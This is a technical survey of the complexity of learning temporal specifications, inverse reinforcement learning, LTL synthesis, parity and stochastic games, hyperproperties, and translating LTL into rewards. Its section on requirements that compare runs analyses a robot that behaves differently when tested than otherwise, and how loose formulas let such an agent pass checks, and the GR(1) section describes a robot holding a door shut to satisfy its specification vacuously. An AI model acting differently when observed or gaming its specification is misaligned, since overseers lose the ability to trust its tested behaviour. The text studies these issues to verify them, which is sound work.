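Allowing a slightly larger automaton doesn't make the problem tractable. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that if the smallest consistent automaton has m states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one with at most m^k states, for any constant k, unless P = NP. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthened this by ruling out an approximation factor of n^(1−ε), for a sample of size n and any ε above 0. Memorizing the sample already achieves a factor of about n, so in the worst case no efficient method does much better.

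Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete even when the sample is a single log over two symbols, with a good-or-bad verdict after every step. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the smallest automaton if the sample contains certain runs that distinguish the target's states, or if every run up to a sufficient length is labeled. With three symbols and a length of 20, the second condition would require labeling 5.2 billion runs.

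### Formulas instead of automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs with the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", and its formulas are easier to read than automata. The size of a formula is the number of symbols and operators in it. The learning problem is the same as before, except that the goal is to find the smallest formula instead of the smallest automaton.

Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) began studying the complexity of this problem in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, where they proved it NP-complete for three fragments of linear temporal logic. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) classified the complexity of every fragment built from "next", "eventually", "always", "and" and "or", without negation or "until". In their setting, each step of a finite run has exactly one label,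 such as "corridor" or "pharmacy".

| Operators in the fragment | Finding the smallest formula |
|---|---|
| "Next" together with "and" or "or" | NP-complete, even with two labels |
| "Eventually" together with "and" | NP-complete, even with three labels |
| "Always" together with "or" | NP-complete, even with three labels |
| "Eventually" and "or" only | Polynomial for a fixed set of labels, NP-complete if the set of labels is part of the input |
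| "Always" and "and" only | Polynomial |
| "And" and "or" only | Polynomial |
| "Next", "eventually" and "always" only | Polynomial |

Ordinary requirements need the hard combinations of operators. In a hospital with only a corridor, a pharmacy and a ward, "stay out of the ward" becomes "always (corridor or pharmacy)". "Visit the pharmacy, then the nurses' desk" becomes "eventually (pharmacy and eventually desk)".

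The dependence on the number of labels comes from the hitting set problem. Suppose each good run passes through several rooms and the only bad run never leaves the corridor. The shortest formula of the form "eventually (room 3 or room 8 or …)" names the smallest set of rooms that includes at least one room from every good run. Choosing that set is NP-complete when the number of rooms can grow.

Approximation is sometimes easier for formulas than for automata. A formula with only "next" and "and" fixes the labels at certain steps, for example "corridor at step 1 and pharmacy at step 4". If the last step it fixes is p, its size is at least p, and fixing every step up to p would bring the size to only 3p − 2. An algorithm can therefore fix every step on which the good runs agree, up to the earliest p that excludes all the bad runs. The resulting formula is less than three times the smallest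 size. The 2021 paper had claimed that no efficient algorithm could beat a factor of log n, where n is the number of runs, and Mascle and colleagues corrected this. However, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size unless P = NP.

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) show in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* that the problem remains NP-complete when "until" is added. They also find that LTL learning becomes easy if there is a fixed limit on the number of operators that join two subformulas, such as "and" and "until". Under the same limit, learning formulas in computation tree logic, which describes branching futures, remains NP-complete if "next" is available.

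Some practical tools translate the search into a series of satisfiability problems for a solver, as in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018). Others enumerate formulas, but the number of candidates rises quickly with size. With two labels and the five operators in the table, there are 119,118 formulas of size 8 and about 40 billion of size 15. Bolt, the tool presented in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025), enumerates formulas up to about size 8 and then builds larger ones only by combining these with "and" and "or". It was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on 70% of the benchmarks, and its formulas were at least as small as theirs in 98% of cases.

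Fixing the shape of the formula also narrows the search. In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) consider only formulas of the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees". Their solver-based tool found a separating formula within three minutes for all 60 benchmarks of this type, while a general LTL learner did so for 33. Each benchmark had only 40 runs of six steps, so these results don't show that learning scales to long logs.

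### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that reads labels and emits a reward at each transition. Section 2's remedy for the recharging task, which was to record whether the robot recharged at its last stop, amounts to a reward machine with two nodes. ("Node" avoids confusion with the states of the MDP.)

A reward machine is formally a Mealy machine, so the results for automata also apply to it. Deciding whether a machine with at most k nodes fits a given set of logs of labels and rewards is NP-complete, which is why *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) uses satisfiability solvers. The problem is hard even for a single log with two distinct labels and two distinct reward values, because the single-log theorem of Dumitru and colleagues also covers Mealy machines.

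When the logs contain no rewards, the machine can sometimes be inferred from behavior alone, as *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows. If an agent in the same MDP state acts differently after two histories, the machine must be in different nodes after those histories. Each such pair becomes a constraint for a satisfiability solver, and the algorithm adds nodes until the constraints have a solution. It provably recovers a machine that induces the same behavior if it is given the policy for all histories of up to |S|u² labels, where |S| is the number of MDP states and u is a limit on the number of nodes. For a patrol task with 16 cells and four nodes, this bound is 256 labels, but histories of up to six labels were enough in practice, and the solver took less than a second. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*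 (2026) extends the approach to cases where the learner must also infer the labels.

### Rewards that explain a demonstration

Given an expert's policy and an MDP without its reward, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized the set of all such rewards, now called the feasible reward set. This set is easy to describe for an explicit MDP.

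Let V(s) be the value of the expert's policy from state s. The policy is optimal if its action in each state earns exactly V(s), counting the discounted value of the next state, and no other action earns more. These are linear conditions on V and the unknown rewards. Solving them for the reward gives

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a)

where the sum runs over next states s′. A(s, a) is the amount by which action a falls short of the expert's, so it is 0 for the expert's own action and at least 0 for the others. (*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the finite-horizon counterpart.) Any choice of V and A that respects these signs gives a feasible reward. With 20 states and 4 actions, V contributes 20 completely free numbers and A another 60 that only have to be nonnegative. Finding one reward takes no search, and a linear program can pick the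 best one by any linear criterion in polynomial time.

This is difficult because many rewards fit the same behavior. Setting all 80 numbers to zero gives a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits anything the expert does. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a solver may well return a constant reward if nothing rules it out.

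Observing the same expert for longer doesn't shrink the set of rewards consistent with its behavior. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) shows that estimating this set to accuracy ε takes on the order of H³|S||A|(|S| + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, where H is the number of steps in a run, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The number of samples is polynomial, but they identify only the set, not the expert's actual reward within it.

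A robot with two states shows why this matters. It is either in the storeroom or in the pharmacy, and at each step it can stay or go to the other room. The expert goes to the pharmacy and stays there. With γ = 0.9, both of these rewards make that policy the only optimal one:

| State and action | R₁: time in the pharmacy | R₂: setting off |
|---|---|---|
| Storeroom, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Storeroom, go | 0 | 1 |
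| Pharmacy, stay | 1 | 0 |
| Pharmacy, go | 1 | −1 |

Under R₁, staying in the pharmacy is worth 10, and leaving for one step before returning is worth 9.1. Under R₂, staying is worth 0, while leaving gives a reward of −1 now and 1 a step later, for a total of −0.1.

Suppose the storeroom door begins to stick, so that each attempt to leave fails half the time. Under R₁, the robot should still go to the pharmacy and stay there, for a value of 10 once it arrives. But R₂ gives a reward of 1 for every attempt to leave the storeroom, and getting back to the pharmacy now takes two attempts on average. Leaving the pharmacy repeatedly is therefore worth 2.41, while staying is worth 0, so a robot that learned R₂ would keep going back to the storeroom.

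Every attempt in the original building succeeded, so the demonstrations gave no information about how to score a failed one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that if the training data depend only on each action's average reward over its possible outcomes, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained for actions whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment.

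### What more computing power would fix

Learning an automaton can take few examples, but finding one that fits them is hard. Inverse reinforcement learning is difficult for nearly the opposite reason. There are at most 10^20 × 2^10 automata with ten states and two symbols. If one of them is correct, a standard bound shows that 1,120 randomly drawn labeled runs are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any ten-state automaton that fits them all misjudges at most 5% of future runs from the same source. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* implies that no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn automata in general if its output must itself be an automaton, unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for all of NP. Faster computers would make it possible to learn larger automata, and a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would remove the obstacle.

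Inverse reinforcement learning is already computationally easy, at least for explicit models, but the demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify the reward. A computer with unlimited power could list all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, but it would have no basis for choosing among them.

Learning from labeled runs has this problem too, because the smallest specification consistent with the runs may not be the intended one. In an example from Kouteili and colleagues, a developer wants the rule "whenever a happens, b eventually follows", but the smallest formula that separates the runs may be "a or not b", which concerns only the first step. In that case, a perfect search for the smallest formula would return the wrong formula more reliably than an imperfect one.

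Shehab and colleagues found a more worrying case in a block-stacking task. The true machine has four nodes and gives a lasting reward for reaching the goal without passing through a forbidden arrangement. A robot that passes through it gets a small reward once and then nothing. In both cases the robot behaves randomly afterward, so its behavior doesn't distinguish success from failure. More than 1,000 four-node machines fit the data. The smallest machine that fits has three nodes, and it merges success and failure into one node.

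Additional data help if they rule out candidates that the existing data leave open. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out that an agent may collect successful runs along only one path, and more runs along that path would reveal little about dead ends or alternatives. For rewards, the most useful variation is in the environment. For example, watching the expert deal with the sticking door would rule out R₂. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner that can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of such experiments to learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible.

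A constant reward still fits optimal behavior in every environment, so identifying the reward completely also requires an assumption about the expert. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) assumes an expert whose random choices reveal how much better one action is than another. Behavior in two suitably different environments then determines the reward up to an added constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the practical problem of choosing informative environments from a fixed list, since expert demonstrations are expensive.

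Several imperfect demonstrators can also narrow the set of feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator a declared limit on how far from optimal they may be, and each limit adds a linear constraint. Adding demonstrators can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it, and if the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can approach the correct one even when none of them is close to optimal. However, if a limit understates how far a demonstrator is from optimal, the set may exclude the true reward.

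When no further data are available, a designer can choose cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards in the feasible set. Suppose the robot is in the pharmacy, the door sticks, and the only candidates are R₁ and R₂. Staying loses 2.4 if R₂ is correct, and shuttling loses 6.2 if R₁ is correct, so the robot should stay. But ten times R₂ fits the demonstrations just as well, and using it instead would raise the loss from staying to 24 and reverse the choice. The comparison therefore needs a common scale, which the demonstrations don't supply. Lazzati and Metelli set one by keeping all rewards between 0 and 1.

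## Checking and synthesizing behavior from temporal logic

Once someone has written a formula for the robot's task or inferred one from examples, they still have to determine whether a given policy satisfies the formula and whether any policy can. The difficulty depends on the length of the formula, how the model is written down, and whether chance or an opponent controls the events that the robot doesn't.

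### What LTL formulas mean

Section 3 used linear temporal logic (LTL) to sort finite logs, but its usual subject is infinite runs. The model labels each state with the facts that hold there, such as "pharmacy" or "door 7 open". A formula is then true or false at each step of a run:

- "Next p" is true if p is true one step later.
- "p until q" is true if q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
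- "Eventually p" is true if p is true now or at some later step.
- "Always p" is true if p is true now and at every later step.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first step. The robot's specification becomes "always not ward, and always eventually pharmacy". "Always eventually" means that at every step the robot still has a pharmacy visit to come, so it visits infinitely often. Swapping the two words to get "eventually always pharmacy" would require the robot to stay in the pharmacy forever from some step on.

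Even this short formula has gaps. A robot that enters the pharmacy once and stays there forever satisfies it, because "pharmacy" stays true. Adding "always eventually not pharmacy" excludes that behavior. The formula also sets no deadline, so a robot that visits at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies it too. Expressing a limit of 30 steps between visits takes about 30 nested uses of "next", and a limit of a million steps takes about a million.

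### From a formula to a policy

A small building can illustrate the standard method for a Markov decision process (MDP). The robot starts in a storeroom. A lift takes it to a corridor with probability 0.9 and to a basement with probability 0.1. The robot can move back and forth between the corridor and the pharmacy, but the only way out of the basement is through the ward. It can also wait in any location.

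The method first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton. For the robot's formula, three internal states are enough: "seen" when the robot is in the pharmacy, "pending" when it is elsewhere, and "failed" once it has entered the ward. An infinite run has no last step at which to accept or reject it, so this automaton accepts a run if it passes through "seen" infinitely often.

The next step is to build the product, a larger MDP whose states each pair a room with an automaton state. Each move of the robot updates both. A stationary policy in the product may depend on history in the original building, because the automaton state serves as memory. For the hospital with 20 doors, the product has up to 31 million states.

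The last stage is a search for end components. An end component is a set of states, with some actions allowed in each, in which the process can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. So, with probability 1, the robot satisfies the formula exactly when it settles into a component that contains "seen". To find the largest components, an algorithm splits the graph into pieces in which every state can reach every other, deletes any action that might lead out of its piece, and repeats until nothing changes.

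In the small building, this leaves three components outside the failed states: waiting in the storeroom, waiting in the basement, and moving between the corridor and the pharmacy. Only the last is accepting. A linear program then finds the policy with the highest probability of reaching an accepting component. Here the best policy is to take the lift, and the robot succeeds with probability 0.9. No policy can succeed from the basement.

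### Where the exponentials enter

For some formulas, the automaton is very large. The usual translation first produces a nondeterministic automaton. At each step, this automaton guesses which parts of the formula will turn out true, and it checks those guesses as the run continues. A formula with n parts allows up to 2^n combinations of guesses.

An analysis of policies can go wrong if the automaton guesses about the future. For example, if a door is open half the time, the requirement "next (door open) or next (door shut)" is always met, but an automaton that guesses now which alternative will come true is right with probability 0.5. If the product treats guesses as moves of the robot, the analysis gives a success probability of 0.5 instead of 1. A deterministic automaton avoids this by tracking every guess that could still be right, but it may need a state for each set of combinations,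 or roughly 2^(2^n) states.

Some formulas require a second exponential. Suppose visitors show n-bit badge codes during the day, and the code shown at closing time must have appeared earlier. For n = 10, a formula of a few hundred symbols can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit. A nondeterministic automaton guesses which earlier code will match and stores only that one. A deterministic automaton has to record which of the 1,024 codes have appeared, so it needs a different state for each of the 2^1024 (about 10^308) possible sets.

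A succinct model adds a third exponential, because the product may need a copy of the automaton for every state that the model describes.

The table separates the formula from the model. Its last column assumes an explicit model and a fixed formula.

| Question | Complexity | Time in the size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Does every run of a system without probabilities satisfy the formula? | PSPACE-complete | Linear |
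| Does a Markov chain satisfy it with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial |
| Does some policy in an MDP satisfy it with probability 1? | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Does some policy satisfy it whatever a hostile environment does? | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |

To check whether every run of a system satisfies a formula, a model checker looks for a counterexample, which is a run that satisfies the negated formula. It searches the product of the system and a nondeterministic automaton for the negated formula, looking for a reachable loop through an accepting state. The automaton can be nondeterministic because one accepting run is enough to expose a violation. The checker can generate states as needed and store only a few at a time, so polynomial memory is enough. The problem is PSPACE-hard because a short formula can describe a computer with n memory cells by stating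 how each cell's next content depends on the cells beside it. A run satisfies this formula exactly when it records a correct computation.

A Markov chain is an MDP with no choices left, such as the one that results when the robot follows a fixed stationary policy. The probability that the chain satisfies a formula can be computed from the standard nondeterministic automaton, without making it deterministic. This automaton has exactly one correct sequence of guesses for each run, so the probabilities of different guesses can be added without counting any run twice.

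Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved the result for MDPs in 1995, and Pnueli and Rosner studied hostile environments in 1989. The lower bounds use a computer with 2^n memory cells, whose contents the policy must write out repeatedly as the computation proceeds. A short formula can compare one cell with its previous contents but not all 2^n, so the environment chooses which cell to check. A hostile environment picks a cell with an error if there is one. A random choice also works, because the policy must succeed with probability 1 and so fails if there is any chance of exposing an error. The environment also controls some of the computer's moves, and deciding who wins the resulting game is 2EXPTIME-complete.

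Since PSPACE is provably smaller than 2EXPTIME, checking a policy's Markov chain is easier than deciding whether an MDP has a suitable policy. But the policy is part of the checker's input, and its size depends on how it is written. Suppose the robot must turn on a light at closing time exactly when the badge code has already appeared that day. Its policy has 2^1024 rows when written as a table with one row per memory state, but a program for it needs only a few lines of code and 1,024 bits of memory. Checking is easy relative to the table's size, but the table is too large to write down, and a checker that receives the program must handle a succinct model.

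Formulas are usually short and models large, so the last column often matters more. The exponential dependence on the formula is manageable for the robot's three-state automaton, but each added door doubles the size of the product. All these bounds also assume known transition probabilities, and learning them raises separate difficulties.

### The agent design problem

Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne posed an early version of this question for AI agents around 2000. Their agent design problem is to decide whether some agent is guaranteed to accomplish a given task in a given environment. An achievement task requires the agent to reach one of a set of good states, and a maintenance task requires it to avoid a set of bad ones, both within a limited number of actions. These tasks are simple to state in LTL, as "eventually good" and "always not bad", so any hardness has to come from the environment.

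The environment's states are listed explicitly, but a program determines which states may come next and can use the whole history to do so. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) summarizes earlier results showing that the problem is PSPACE-complete if an action can have several possible outcomes and NP-complete if it has only one. The problem is in P if outcomes depend only on the current state.

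The problem is hard because the environment can take turns with the agent in setting the variables of a logical formula. The agent chooses true or false for x₁, the environment sets y₁, the agent chooses x₂, and so on. The environment then moves to a good state if the formula is true. An agent that remembers everything can let x₂ depend on y₁. Deciding whether it can always reach the good state means deciding whether there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂, and so on, with the formula true at the end, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. If the environment sets no variables, the agent only has to find values that make the formula true, which is satisfiability.

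Laurence and colleagues then studied reactive agents, which have no memory and, like stationary policies, act on the current state alone. A reactive agent has no record of y₁ when it chooses x₂, so it must fix all the x's in advance. The problem is then to decide whether some choice of the x's works for all values of the y's. This is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE. Restricting memory therefore makes the design problem easier, provided Σ₂ᵖ and PSPACE differ, but a successful reactive agent may not exist even when one with memory does.

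A reactive agent also has the advantage of being small, since it is a table with one action per state, while an agent with full memory may need an exponentially long program. Letting the agent see its last k states and actions leaves the complexity unchanged for any fixed k, but the table grows quickly with k. With 20 states, 4 actions and k = 5, it can have up to 80^5 entries, or about 3.3 billion.

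A short table also makes the agent easier to check. If each action has only one outcome, the checker can run the agent once and see whether it fails. If actions can have several outcomes, checking is in coNP, because a single failing run proves that the agent is unsafe.

### Hostile environments and GR(1)

If staff shut the doors at random, and each door has some chance of opening at every step, then every door opens infinitely often with probability 1. But a hostile environment could lock the pharmacy forever, in which case no policy would meet the specification. The designer therefore has to state an assumption, for example "if every door is open infinitely often, the robot stays out of the ward and visits the pharmacy infinitely often".

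This formula belongs to GR(1), the fragment that Kouteili and colleagues used in section 3. GR(1) formulas can include rules about the starting state and single steps, and a main condition of the form "if each assumption holds infinitely often, then so does each guarantee". Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that synthesis from such formulas takes time polynomial in the number of states.

For each guarantee in turn, their algorithm computes the states from which the robot can either make progress toward that guarantee or keep some assumption about the environment false. It discards all other states and repeats until a full pass discards nothing. The resulting policy pursues the guarantees in rotation and needs to store only which one comes next. The algorithm avoids building a doubly exponential automaton because each condition translates directly into a deterministic automaton with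 just a couple of states.

A later version takes on the order of m·n·N² steps for m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, where each step processes a whole set of states at once. With 20 door assumptions, two guarantees and the hospital's 10.5 million states, that bound is 4.4 × 10^15 steps, but real problems usually need far fewer. Because N is still exponential in the number of variables, GR(1) lowers the complexity from doubly to singly exponential in the size of a succinct description.

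The robot may be able to satisfy the main condition by making an assumption false. For example, if it can park against door 7 and hold it shut, it can make "every door is open again and again" false and never visit the pharmacy. A correct synthesis algorithm may return this policy. Designers can prevent this by making assumptions only about things the robot can't influence.

### Parity, mean-payoff and stochastic games

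Synthesis for requirements outside GR(1) uses parity games, in which two players, Even and Odd, move a token along a graph forever. Each position has a whole number called its priority, and Even wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. The robot plays Even. Positions in the pharmacy have priority 2, those in other rooms have priority 1, and all positions after the robot has entered the ward have priority 3.

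*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that deterministic parity automata can express every omega-regular objective that arises in formal analysis of systems, and that combining such an automaton with a game graph gives a parity game. A general method for LTL synthesis therefore ends by solving a parity game.

In a parity game, the winner has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. A table of the winner's moves therefore proves who wins, and an algorithm can check it in polynomial time. Deciding the winner is thus in both NP and coNP, so it can't be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP. For decades, though, nobody found a polynomial algorithm. Calude, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, reduced the time from n^O(√n) to n^(log m + 6), where n is the number of positions and m the number of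 priorities. For 1,000 positions and eight priorities, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of steps from about 10^95 to 10^27. Their algorithm also runs in polynomial time when the number of priorities is fixed.

Some specifications concern amounts rather than recurring events. In a mean-payoff game, every move carries a reward, and the players compete over the long-run average. Any parity game can be converted into a mean-payoff game by giving priority p the reward B^p when p is even and −B^p when p is odd, where B exceeds the number of positions. The highest priority on any loop then dominates the average. These rewards grow exponentially with p, so an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the rewards is slow on these games. Stochastic games add positions where chance moves the token. In a simple stochastic game, one player tries to reach a target and the other tries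 to prevent it. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, show how to replace the priorities in a stochastic parity game with a target to reach.

The methods that worked for parity games didn't seem to extend to mean-payoff and stochastic games. But in October 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed a family of manuscripts on quasipolynomial algorithms for all three. The manuscript on stochastic mean-payoff games gives an algorithm that takes 2^O((log L)²) steps to decide which positions have nonnegative value, where L is the length of the input. If the constant hidden by the O is 1 and L = 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for an algorithm that takes 2^L steps.

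*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gave a similar result for simple stochastic games in the same month, using a different method. The values of a discounted game are the only numbers that stay the same when every position's value is recomputed from its neighbors' values. Repeating that update converges to the answer, but with a discount factor of 1 − 2^−50 it can take around 10^15 rounds. The paper's algorithm instead encloses the values in a cube with one dimension per position. In each round it finds, for every dimension, which of the two opposite faces it can safely move inward by an eighth of the width. Starting from width 1, it takes 104 rounds to reach a width of one millionth. Most of the computation goes into choosing the faces, which the algorithm does by repeatedly solving problems with half as many dimensions and combining weakly reliable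 answers by majority vote.

Polynomial algorithms had appeared by the end of November. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) solves a mean-payoff game with k chance positions in N^O(2^k) operations, where N measures the size of the graph. When k = 0, this bound is polynomial and doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so the conversion above puts parity games in P. The algorithm keeps a policy for each player and computes the payoff each policy guarantees against the best reply. Every update at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees. The possible gaps fall into a polynomial number of narrow ranges, so the gap closes after polynomially many updates.

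Each additional chance position roughly squares the running time of this method. The method replaces the position with an endpoint of unknown value and runs the solver for the simpler game symbolically, and every comparison in that run may need another run of the same solver. The hospital has millions of chance positions, one for each state and move. On November 28, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reported a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, without limiting the number of chance positions.

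The new algorithms don't change the 2EXPTIME bound for LTL synthesis, because the game built from a formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, and even a polynomial algorithm has to go through it. The 2017 algorithm was already fast enough to keep the total time doubly exponential. The new algorithms help most when the game can be written out explicitly and its objective needs many priorities or involves long-run averages.

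### Requirements that compare runs

An overseer may want the robot to act the same whether or not it is being tested. No LTL formula can express this, because an LTL formula applies to each run separately. A robot that always moves slowly and one that always moves fast are both consistent, so a correct formula would have to accept the runs of both. A third robot moves slowly in tests and fast otherwise. Each of its runs is also a run of one of the consistent robots, so the formula would accept the third robot too.

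Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term hyperproperty for a requirement on a whole set of runs. HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues defined in 2014, extends LTL by putting "for every run" and "there is a run" in front of a formula that may refer to several runs at once.

A correct version of the test requirement says that, for every two runs, the robot's actions must match at least until its observations first differ in something other than the test flag. It is not enough to require matching actions only when the observations always match apart from the flag. A robot that enters the ward only when nobody is testing it satisfies that weaker version, because entering the ward changes what it observes and makes the condition false. The designer also has to decide which differences count. If test buildings have newer carpets and carpet differences count, a robot can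 behave differently on the newer carpet and still satisfy the requirement.

Checking this formula is little harder than checking an LTL formula. The checker runs two copies of the system side by side and applies an LTL method to the pair. With explicit models, the hospital's 10.5 million states become about 10^14 pairs, but in a succinct description the second copy only doubles the number of variables. The problem stays PSPACE-complete as long as all the quantifiers are the same kind.

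Mixing the quantifiers makes model checking much harder. A robot that breaks ties arbitrarily may act differently on two runs with the same observations, so the formula for consistent robots is too strict for it. One could instead require that for every tested run there is an untested run with the same observations and actions. The matching run may depend on what happens later, so the checker has to track the set of all states that the untested copy might have reached, and a system with N states has 2^N such sets. With one switch between "for every" and "there is", model checking is EXPSPACE-complete, and for a fixed formula it is PSPACE-complete in the size of an explicit system. Each further switch can add another exponential.

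Synthesis from HyperLTL is undecidable in general. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that this holds even for formulas that use only "for every" and compare just two runs. Such formulas can require one output to depend only on one input and another output only on a different input. The policy then has to behave like two controllers that can't communicate, and Pnueli and Rosner had proved in 1990 that synthesizing such controllers is undecidable. In their proof, each controller must output the computation of an arbitrary program, and the specification compares the two outputs, so a correct pair of controllers exists only if the program has the behavior being tested for.

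Synthesis remains decidable with the test requirement alone. A deterministic robot ignores the flag exactly when it could behave the same way without receiving it, so the designer can remove the flag from its inputs and synthesize a policy that uses the rest. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. In undecidable cases, limiting the policy's memory restores decidability because it leaves finitely many candidates to model-check. If none passes, a policy with more memory might still satisfy the specification.

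HyperLTL also doesn't account for how likely runs are. The requirement holds whenever every tested run has an untested counterpart, even if the robot enters the ward in 1% of tests but in half of its ordinary shifts. HyperPCTL formulas, which Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour introduced in 2018, can compare probabilities. A formula might require that the chances of entering the ward from a tested start and from an untested start differ by at most 0.01. On an explicit Markov chain, an algorithm can check a fixed formula of this kind in polynomial time by solving linear equations for both probabilities and comparing them.

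In an MDP, the formula can also quantify over policies. For example, it can state that some policy enters the ward more often outside tests. Checking such formulas is undecidable when policies can be randomized and depend on history. A formula can require a policy to act the same way in situations it could otherwise tell apart, as in planning with hidden information, which is undecidable over an unlimited horizon. Ábrahám, Bonakdarpour and colleagues showed in 2020 that the problem is decidable for deterministic stationary policies, because an explicit MDP has only finitely many of them. Deciding only whether some such policy satisfies a fixed formula is in NP, because the policy's table serves as the proof.

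The restriction to stationary policies leaves out the agents that would worry an overseer most. A stationary policy can react to a test only if the current state reveals it, but an agent with memory could infer from a long series of observations that it is being tested. If a particular agent has a known, finite memory, the overseer can add that memory to the state. This again gives a Markov chain, and comparing the two probabilities takes time polynomial in the chain's size. For a neural network, however, the chain is far too large to list, and a transformer can encode some temporal rules in far less space than an LTL formula.

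## Translating temporal logic into rewards

The synthesis methods of section 4 require known transition probabilities, but a hospital may not know how often each door opens until a robot has tried it. Reinforcement learning is designed for this situation. The learner is given the states and actions and can take steps in the environment or reset to the start, but it receives only sampled transitions. Standard algorithms maximize a reward, so an engineer with an LTL formula would like to turn it into a reward and run one of these algorithms.

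### What a translation must preserve

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines when a translation from a formula to a reward is correct. An optimality-preserving translation is an algorithm that takes the states, actions, starting state, labels and formula, and returns a reward. For every possible choice of transition probabilities, any policy that maximizes this reward must also maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. The algorithm can't use the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

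A reward machine can supply rewards that depend on history. The machine usually follows the formula's automaton, and the learner works in the product from section 4. The learner can build this product as it goes by updating the automaton's state after each sampled step. The designer still has to decide which steps earn a reward and how to total the rewards over an infinite run.

### Why no discount factor is safe

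Suppose the formula is "eventually pharmacy" and the robot gets a single reward of 1 on the step after it first arrives. With discount factor γ, a run that arrives after k steps scores γ^k. A safe route always reaches the pharmacy, in 500 steps. A risky route takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, but otherwise traps the robot for good. The formula favors the safe route, by 1 to 0.9. The discounted scores are as follows:

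| γ | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 0.856 |
| 0.999 | 0.606 | 0.896 |
| 0.9999 | 0.951 | 0.900 |

The safe route has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ^495 exceeds 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9998. A designer who knew both routes could choose 0.9999. But with that value, the risky route has the higher reward if the safe route is 1,054 steps longer. If the risky route succeeds with probability 0.99, a difference of 101 steps is enough.

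A more elaborate reward doesn't solve the problem. Alur and colleagues describe a four-state environment in which no discounted reward machine works for every choice of probabilities. In a hospital version, the robot can take a lift or wait at a door. Suppose at first that the lift always reaches the pharmacy and the door never opens. A correct reward must then favor the lift by some margin, and because of discounting, all rewards after some step t together contribute less than half of that margin.

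Now suppose the lift fails very occasionally, and the door opens so rarely that it almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps. Waiting reaches the pharmacy with probability 1 and the lift doesn't, so the robot should wait. But the first t steps are almost the same as before, so the lift still yields more reward. The proof doesn't rely on the machine having finite memory, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. A similar proof works for safety requirements such as "always not ward".

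### What a learner can guarantee

A learner could instead work directly from the formula, without rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this doesn't restore the PAC guarantee available for discounted rewards. They call a formula PAC-learnable if some algorithm, in every environment, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

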